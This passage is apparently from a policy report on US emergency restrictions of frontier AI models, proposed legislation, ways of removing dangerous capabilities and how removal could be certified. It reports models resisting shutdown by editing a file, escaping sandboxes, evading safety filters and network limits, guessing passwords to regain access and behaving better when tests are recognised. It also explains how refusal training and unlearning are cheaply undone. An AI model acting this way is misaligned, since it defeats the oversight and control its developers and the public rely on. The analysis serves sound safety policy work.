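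The order also affected other companies. The government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June setting up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. That threat makes the system hardly voluntary, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios it was "a de-facto licensing regime". Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

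Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received reasons, a chance to see the evidence and, normally, time to repair the model first. It would not have had ordinary court review, because the controls ended well within the 45-day provisional period. The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied, since its list of covered incidents doesn't include people bypassing a model's safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one in June would be unenforceable if it relied on that risk. But an administration could instead cite fears of Chinese spying and argue that export-control law still applied.

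### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

Two days before the June order, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government should have this power, but only under a fair and transparent process set out in law. On 16 October, Politico published a discussion draft of Anthropic's proposed process, which the company had been showing to congressional offices.

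Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The department would have to show an imminent risk of catastrophic harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act would instead let officials act first and defend the order later.

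Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The June order supports that criticism, because the Commerce Department went from a warning to a shutdown in about a day without asking a judge. The draft would require a judge's approval and bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

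Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay may matter less than the burden of proof. The government would probably have lost on the evidence made public in June. That would have been the right result if Anthropic's account is accurate, but inconclusive tests might also lead a judge to reject a warning about a model that is dangerous.

The draft also gives evaluators too much time to report an imminent danger. Their 72-hour deadline would start when they complete their assessment, so an evaluator who found a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could lawfully wait until the end. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline starts when the evaluator determines that the danger exists. The draft also omits AI-accelerated AI development, which Anthropic's June framework listed as a catastrophic risk, so a judge could not stop a model for that reason alone.

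Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the framework's ideas into legal language because policymakers wanted to see how they would look as a bill. He added that it left out some measures the company wants in law, partly because some of its ideas were still new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded and argued that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for. This seems right, because lawmakers who want a compromise will start from the text in front of them. But Anthropic also had a principled reason to want a judge involved. It had just lost access to its own product on the basis of evidence that, by its account, the government had described only verbally.

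The draft would override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that Congress should not do this without federal rules at least as strong as the strongest in its framework. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

In September, Semafor reported that the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. If it covers only those risks, it will not apply to shutdown resistance or most hacking.

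### Who would run the tests

The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. At least every six months, the organisation would send its findings to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first.

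The developer would choose its own examiner, which creates a conflict of interest. The department would have to write rules on conflicts and check that each organisation was independent of the AI industry. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would only have to register. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the company they test could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That rule helps, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason not to upset the client. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

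Obernolte's bill includes some safeguards against this. The department could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the organisation had flagged the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. The department could also order another assessment to check the findings. But the bill would protect licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main risk would be losing the licence. Without that protection, small testing firms might not be able to afford the work. It would be better for the department to assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

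Government testers can also have conflicts of interest. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government was targeting the company, though Sacks denied a connection. Amazon, whose report started the June episode, was a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. An outside evaluator with no stake in either side would have been easier to believe, though none of this makes the finding wrong.

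An evaluator also needs to see the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would entitle verification organisations to unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Their reports would have to describe any important limits on that access. The department could see the full report, and the public version would omit trade secrets and security details. When METR assessed Anthropic, it saw much of the redacted evidence but had no power to act on it. The bill would let an official with that power see such evidence as well.

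Developers would not have to hire an organisation until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take the work. Some states may act sooner. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require outside assessments every four months, and Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

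### The cost of each mistake

A government can err by stopping a safe model or by failing to stop a dangerous one. Suppose the first mistake costs *C* for a six-week stop, the second costs *H*, and the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*. The expected cost of stopping the model is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of leaving it alone is *p* × *H*, so stopping it is cheaper when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *C* is $2 billion and *H* is $100 billion, officials should act when the chance of danger is above about 2%. If *H* is only $1 billion, roughly where the FRONTIER Act starts to treat property damage as catastrophic, the threshold rises to about 67%.

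The figures are invented, and deaths don't convert neatly into dollars, but the calculation explains much of the disagreement. Someone worried about a permanent loss of control will accept many more false alarms than someone worried about an expensive but recoverable cyberattack. The calculation also supports starting with a short provisional order, which costs less than a long one and so needs less evidence. Each renewal adds to the cost, so it should require stronger evidence, but the FRONTIER Act applies the same standard every time.

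Stopping a safe model can do harm that is easy to overlook. Moussouris said defenders need to use AI models to find flaws, exactly as Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign nationals could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods, which helps explain why an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. Companies may also become less willing to share worrying findings with the government if one report can lead to a product being taken off the market overnight.

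The government can also make both mistakes at once. On 27 June, Fable 5 was still offline because of a bypass that had produced fairly routine work. That same day, OpenAI let the test behind the Hugging Face break-in continue despite an early warning.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, arguing that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. This objection is stronger against the bill than against an emergency order, because the bill's pause would stop a whole class of work without a finding about any particular model, and the losses would grow for as long as the pause lasted.

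Sanders and Casar answer that companies should not decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable or when to stop. Their argument does not reduce the benefits ITIF describes, but those benefits are not evidence that the danger is small. The sponsors still need to explain why they would pause all advanced work rather than stop only the models that fail a test. Their best argument is that the tests are not yet good enough to identify dangerous models.

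## What can be done to remove a capability

If an agency finds that a model has a dangerous capability, it could order the developer to remove it instead of keeping the model off the market permanently. Sanders and Casar want a federal agency to supervise such work, but their summary doesn't specify a method, and Congress has not passed their bill, S. 5493. The developer would have at least six options, from least to most thorough: block some people's access, filter the model's requests and answers, train the model to refuse, make it unlearn the capability, train a new model without the relevant material, or destroy the model.

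The summary's definition of superintelligence includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities, which suggests that the sponsors would not accept hiding such an ability if someone could easily restore it. The line about shutdown commands and cyberattacks has no such wording, so a developer could argue that a good filter counts as removal even though the model would still have the ability.

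### Blocking, filtering and refusal

Anthropic blocks access to some capabilities by releasing one model as two products. Anthropic says that Fable 5, which is for general use, has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and that Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. Whether a customer can get help with an attack therefore depends on which product Anthropic lets them use.

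Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, describes a cyber filter that uses a probe to monitor the model's internal activity in every exchange. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, and their combined results determine whether the conversation is blocked. The filter lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but stops it from searching compiled programs for flaws, which is more often an attacker's technique. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

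A filter like this can hide an improvement in a model's skill from ordinary customers. Anthropic reported in May that Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests with safeguards off, but about equal with them on. An agency that tested only the version on sale would have concluded that the new model was no more skilled than the old one.

Refusal training builds a barrier into the model by teaching it to decline dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability intact. People can often get past the wrapper with cleverly worded requests or a little further training.

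These measures do little damage to the rest of the model, and a developer can adjust them within days. Their main drawback is that they block legitimate work, and how much they block depends heavily on how strict the developer makes them. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected the new model's cyber filter to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to delete particular knowledge or skills from a trained model. One common method gives the model two sets of text, one to forget and one to keep, and trains it to lower the quantity

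*L* = −*L*(forget) + α × *L*(keep)

where each *L* on the right is the model's error on that set. Lowering the total pushes the error on the forbidden text up and the error on everything else down. The number α sets how much weight the developer gives to keeping the rest of the model intact. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up and tries to leave it alone otherwise.

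*K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes methods like these, which change the model's weights and can badly damage its general ability, from methods that interfere only while the model is running. The second kind preserves general ability but may leave the knowledge in the model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning methods delete information from a model's weights or hide it. They count a fact as removed only if the weights contain no trace of it. For example, if a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, nothing in its weights should indicate which year is correct.

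Nobody can check directly whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights, so researchers tested it indirectly. They had a model with 8 billion weights unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event doesn't help a model guess the date of an unrelated one, so correct answers about the remaining fifth had to come from information still in the weights. For facts from the model's original training, the unlearned model's score was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

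Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning until the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep fell to 25%, about the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Retraining still brought back most of the "forgotten" dates. Two of the three methods did much better on invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model just before unlearning, with a recovery rate below 35%. Experiments on newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

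Two years later, little had changed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey published in July 2026, found that no current method reliably makes a model truly forget. Most evaluations measure what a model outputs, but attacks on unlearned models show that the knowledge is still in the weights.

The method in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) had more encouraging results, greatly reducing a model's score on questions about offensive cybersecurity with minimal effect on general computing questions. This suggests the two kinds of knowledge can be separated, at least in a quiz. But Deeb and Roger's models also gave far fewer correct answers until someone retrained them, so the knowledge may still be there. A quiz also doesn't measure whether a model can break into a network.

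### Leaving material out of the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous capability by filtering its training data, which would leave no capability for the model to hide. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They screened the training documents for terms linked to biological threats, and their stricter filter removed about one document in 12. For safety, they tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

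The filtered models did much worse on those questions and no worse on unrelated subjects, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on relevant text, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even retraining on harmless text, which companies often do to adapt a model to their own work, quickly weakened the added safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, so a customer would be less likely to restore it by accident.

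The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could likewise find some of the missing information, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the agent. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this by training a model on filtered data and giving trusted users a separate library of the missing material.

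In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data more precisely by removing individual words and word fragments (tokens) instead of whole documents, so the rest of a useful article could stay in. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. At the largest size, 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one 30th of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

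In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared filtering with unlearning and with a new method, again using medicine. The new method filters the documents and then, at regular intervals during training, pushes the model away from some of the removed documents. The table gives the results for models with about a billion weights. The middle columns show how much higher each model's error on test questions was than an unfiltered model's. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

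| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Retraining needed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 |

Unlearning raised the error on medicine the most, so it looks best if the models are tested before any retraining. But Glarou and Jaggi's method took nearly 14 times as much retraining to undo as unlearning did. An agency that judged removal by test scores alone would have picked unlearning, which was one of the two easiest methods to reverse, apart from plain filtering.

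Every method in the table that seriously damaged knowledge of medicine also damaged knowledge of biology, though general knowledge hardly suffered. Even the best result is modest in absolute terms, because two million tokens of retraining is roughly 0.01% of the about 20 billion tokens used to train a model of this size.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with biology models, which work with protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). For other proteins, they improved 99% as much. But restoring the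 largest model's lost performance cost no more than about $80 in computing.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would now cost less than $100 if suitable data is available. This is consistent with the 2025 results, because O'Brien and colleagues had warned that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". They expected data to be the main obstacle, since the harmless test material they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. The newer studies confirm that filtering can make a model worse at a chosen subject without ruining its other abilities, but they cast doubt on whether the effect is permanent.

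### Training again, or destroying the model

Filtering the training data doesn't change a model that already exists, so an agency that required it after a bad test result would in effect be ordering the developer to train a replacement. Repeating a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, at the chip price and speed assumed earlier for the Kill Switch Act's threshold. The developer would also have to find all the relevant material among hundreds of millions of documents.

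One possible way to avoid starting again each time is to make a model unlearn a subject and then train a fresh model to imitate it. Rathi and Radford describe earlier work by Lee and colleagues (2025) that did this. The new model copied the first model's ignorance of the subject without inheriting the knowledge still hidden in it. But O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee's models had at most 500 million weights and went through only 500 steps of retraining.

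The other approach confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training, so the developer can later cut that part out. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can then produce both a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. An agency could order the removal quickly, but only if the developer had prepared for it before training.

Deleting every copy of the weights certainly removes the capability, along with everything useful the model could do. But the developer would still have the data, code and expertise that produced the model, and could build another. An order to destroy a model would therefore need to cover backups and ban rebuilding it, as the Sanders–Casar proposal would for superintelligence.

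### What happened when Anthropic held back cyber skill

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Some dangerous biology fits that description, but cyber skill mostly does not. Fixing a memory error requires understanding how the program goes wrong, and exploiting the error starts from the same understanding.

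When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, that is, to lower them relative to its general capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber ability to be similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, while its general capabilities had improved. This is consistent with partial success, but only a comparison with a version trained without those efforts could show how much they achieved.

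For the next two Opus models, 4.8 and 5, Anthropic intentionally avoided training on cyber tasks. Opus 5 became much better at them anyway. Anthropic's tests, run with the safeguards off, compare it with Opus 4.8 and with the stronger Mythos 5:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete attacks on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
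| Working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains in ability. It gave the same explanation in June for the cyber skill of Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into attacks. Avoiding cyber training may explain this gap, because turning flaws into attacks is a more specialised skill, while finding them is closer to ordinary debugging. The comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation, because Mythos 5 is a different and generally stronger model.

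AISI saw less of a gap when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks, finding the model about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one network, "The Last Ones", in eight of ten attempts. No model had finished a newer network with basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 there, one further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. These networks contain weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an intruder can get a long way without inventing a new attack.

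Some unauthorised access takes hardly any skill. While Anthropic was using an unfinished version of Opus 5 internally, the model accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Developers could not remove a model's knowledge that people choose weak passwords and still have a useful office assistant.

Anthropic's later releases rely more heavily on safeguards outside the model. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model to launch with cyber and biology safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. On this evidence, if an agency ordered a developer to remove cyber skill from a leading coding model, the developer would probably add a filter instead. If the agency insisted on removing the skill itself, it would have to accept a model that is worse at programming, and nobody has shown how much worse.

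### Shutdown resistance and AI research

Removing shutdown resistance mostly means changing what a model tends to do. In Palisade's experiments, a model only had to edit a file to stay running, and a developer couldn't prevent that by removing a list of dangerous facts from the training data. Even if the developer also removed every story about a computer that refuses to be switched off, the model might still work out that it can't finish a task once someone has stopped it.

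The closest evidence on filtering out a tendency is discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones, and the team that trained them had found they were sometimes easier to trick. One explanation is that a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this applies to tendencies but not to scientific facts. If they are right, filtering out examples of machines resisting their operators could backfire, though their evidence concerns toxic text and does not directly address shutdown.

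Developers can therefore only train the behaviour they want, give clearer instructions and put the off switch out of the model's reach. Newer Claude models leave a weakened sandbox much less often than older ones, which suggests that training helps, but it doesn't bring the rate to zero. Opus 5 did better than any earlier Claude model in Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, yet monitoring of its internal use still caught it trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. An order to "remove" the behaviour would therefore still need to set a maximum rate and require a working off switch outside the model's reach.

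The ability to do AI research is the hardest of the three to remove because it consists largely of programming, designing experiments and reasoning about results, which are the skills customers pay for. For example, Anthropic found Opus 5 about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5, although neither comes close to replacing the company's own researchers. A developer could leave machine-learning papers out of the training data, but the open-book results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a capable model could use much of the missing material if someone gave it the papers.

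Anthropic has put safeguards on Fable 5 that cover the development of frontier language models. Such safeguards can limit what customers do, but legislators mainly worry about a developer using its own model to build the next one, and the developer controls the safeguards. California's pending SB 27 would restrict that use, which seems more practical than ordering the developer to remove the model's ability to do it.

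### Models that anyone can download

The shallow measures hardly work once a developer publishes a model's weights. People who run the model on their own computers don't have to use the developer's filter, and nobody checks who they are. Refusal training and unlearning remain in the downloaded model, but Maiwald and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training can undo them at negligible cost.

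Leaving material out of the training data is the best protection available for such models, and it is worthwhile for biology. It keeps the knowledge from people who would only ask the model questions and from those who lack the data or expertise to retrain it. It would do less to stop a well-organised group that can assemble the missing material. The protection would probably be weaker still for cyber skills, because anyone can get large amounts of source code and published descriptions of software flaws.

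An agency also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It could order the developer to delete its own copy and take down the files, but other people's copies would keep working. S. 5493 would make possession of a banned system a crime, which might persuade companies and universities to delete their copies but would have little effect on people abroad or on anyone willing to keep one secretly. An order to remove a capability from an open model therefore has to come before publication, when the developer has the only copy.

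## What a certificate of removal could rest on

A developer that has filtered, retrained or rebuilt a restricted model will want permission to use it again, and someone will have to decide whether the repair worked. Congress has not passed any of the proposals relevant to that decision. The FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed rules. It would require every emergency order to state the criteria for lifting it and, if the developer could fix the problem, to describe the fix. The developer could apply to have all or part of the order lifted, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 14 days to answer.

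The Secretary would have to lift the order if the developer met the stated criteria, or if using the model again would not present an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither condition requires the model to have lost the capability. A model that could still break into a bank's computers might qualify if it had a good filter, and the Secretary could let vetted security firms use it while keeping it from everyone else. A final order also lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding of danger, so a developer could get its model back because the government's evidence was out of date, without showing that its repair worked.

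Fourteen days is rarely enough time to produce evidence, though it is enough to read it. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to assess AI research there. A developer would do better to finish its tests before applying, because the Secretary could summarily reject a second application that didn't rest largely on new facts.

The bill's rules on altered models make repair harder than its sponsor may have intended. Unless the order provides otherwise, an order restricting a model also covers any version the developer makes by changing its weights, whether by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, compression or merging with another model. Unlearning changes the weights, so a model repaired that way would stay under the order until the Secretary lifted it. If the order suspended development as well as sale, it might forbid the retraining that the repair needs, so a sensible order would exempt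 repair work. The developer could still give the model to outside evaluators, because the bill does not count that as deployment.

The order would also cover any later model trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. That includes models produced by one of the more promising repairs, in which a developer makes a model unlearn a subject and then trains a fresh model to imitate it. The order wouldn't cover a model trained from scratch on filtered data, unless the restricted model had written much of that data. The bill doesn't define "substantial". If 2% of a new model's training text came from the restricted model, a developer would call that trivial, even though that text might be what teaches the new model to hack.

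An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would not cover a rival that had independently copied the model's skills from its public answers, so the Secretary would need a separate order for that rival.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for an audit after an order, but only to check that the company complied. If the order was to shut a model down, inspectors would confirm that it was off. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights. That makes sense because investigators may want to rerun the model, but it means the model would still have the capability after the company passed the audit.

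Sanders and Casar set a harder task in their summary, the supervised removal of the capabilities themselves, but no standard for judging success.

### What a clean test can bound

Showing that a model does something takes far less evidence than showing that it doesn't. AISI's testers saw Mythos 5 take unapproved actions in nine of 43 runs, which was enough to show that it would. If they had seen none in 43 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7%.

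That figure comes from the rule of three, which also gave the bounds for the shutdown tests. If no failures occur in a set of trials, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
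| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A run of 300 clean trials can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that would fail thousands of times in a million uses, and for some kinds of failure even one would be too many. Running large numbers of long trials soon becomes impractical. The break-ins during Anthropic's exercises took 10 to 34 hours, and 3 million trials of 20 hours each would need 60 million hours of running time.

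The same arithmetic favours an attacker. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^300).

A developer could also pass by retaking the test. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its developer could repeat the 300-trial test 14 times and report only the best result, it would have about an even chance of passing. A certifier therefore needs a record of every attempt, including private rehearsals.

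Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each one ten times. If the scenario almost entirely determines what the model does, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound is closer to 10% than 1%. Repeating one attack 300 times has the same weakness, because it shows little about attacks that nobody has tried.

The bound also fails if the test conditions differ from real use. Suppose a model behaves perfectly when its task is possible, but breaks into other systems half the time when it isn't. If 4% of customers' tasks are impossible, the model's failure rate in use is 2%. Testers who set only possible tasks would see no failures however many trials they ran, and after 300 trials they would report an upper bound of 1%, half the true rate. Evaluation awareness can cause the same error even when the tasks match, if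 the model behaves better because it recognises a test.

### Evidence beyond a passed test

Outside testers are still the natural starting point for a certificate. AISI had no stake in Mythos 5, and its test revealed behaviour that Anthropic then had to investigate. But Anthropic also reports that AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, which makes the tests safer for bystanders but less like the conditions in which the problem appeared. A certifier would need either a replica of the internet realistic enough to fool the model or permission to run a riskier test.

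Tests after further training measure how easily someone could bring a missing ability back. They have shown that much of what unlearning seems to delete is still in the weights, so a certifier who skipped them would often mistake suppression for removal. When researchers restore an ability for $80, they prove that restoring it costs no more than $80, but when a team spends $1 million and fails, a cleverer team might still succeed for less. A certifier could fairly report the budget, data and methods used in the failed attempt, but shouldn't describe the $1 million as the price of restoring the ability.

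Evidence from a model's internals could in principle show an ability that the model doesn't display. Anthropic's investigators have used such evidence to connect a model's awareness of a test to particular choices, and the company's cyber filter uses internal signals to spot suspicious requests. In both cases, people already knew what to look for. Nobody has shown that these tools can list everything a model knows, so a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that an ability is absent. The tools would help most in judging whether a good test score can be trusted, for example by showing that the model recognised it was being tested.

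Training data records can show what a developer left out. They are also the best evidence on whether a later model is "derived" from a restricted one, since two models can give similar answers without either having learned from the other. But a model can acquire a skill that nobody meant to teach it, as Opus 5 did with cyber tasks. A certificate based only on its training records would have described the training correctly but wrongly implied that the model lacked those skills. Training records would deserve much more weight for narrow factual knowledge, such as some of the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out.

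Monitoring after release is the only one of these methods that observes real use on a large scale. Suppose a developer monitors 3 million uses, sees no failures, and has a monitor that catches half of them. Dividing three by the 1.5 million uses in which it would have noticed a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of two in a million, far lower than any affordable laboratory test could establish. The weak point is the estimate that the monitor catches half of failures. Developers estimate this rate by planting failures for the monitor to find, and a model that is hiding its actions may be harder to catch than the planted examples.

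A developer can also easily miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests and found three break-ins. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in only while assembling records to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

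The second search is fairly good evidence that there was no fifth break-in of that kind, but an inspector who had accepted the first search would have certified the wrong number. Claude did the reviewing, so a certifier would want people or another company's model to check at least a sample.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. A security blogger's post on the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic then retroactively changed its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. If an agency had lifted an order because of that classifier, its certificate would have been wrong for most of a year. Regular tests with planted requests should catch such faults, and they cost little.

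### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

No agency has yet certified that a developer removed a dangerous capability from a frontier model. The closest case is METR's review of Anthropic's broader claim that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

Anthropic built its argument from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its tests. The remaining claims concern known misalignment, misalignment that appears only in some contexts, deliberate tampering, and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

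Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the models lacking either the ability or the inclination to cause a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the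 public evidence suggested.

A certifier could agree with a developer's conclusion and still refuse to certify its argument. METR did much the same in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A law that required an evaluator to judge only whether a model was safe would have produced two approvals. The law should also require the evaluator to judge whether the developer's evidence would have revealed a danger if there had been one.

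METR's reason for agreeing matters even more for how long a certificate should last. METR put most trust in the model's limited capability, and that part of the argument will weaken soonest. Limited capability is a good reason to think a model safe today, but it is little evidence that its successor will be safe. METR's own staff reported a month later that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The security blogger likewise observed that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress.

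A law could demand a more thorough review than this one, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part or vetoed publication, though it did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. METR later used extensive internal data to review automated research, and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so the comparison is loose, but an evaluator who sees only the developer's argument can judge little more than whether it is coherent.

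The review also came 97 days after the date the claim covered, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 in the meantime. A certificate lasting 90 days from the date of the evidence would have expired before METR published.

### OpenAI's safety cases

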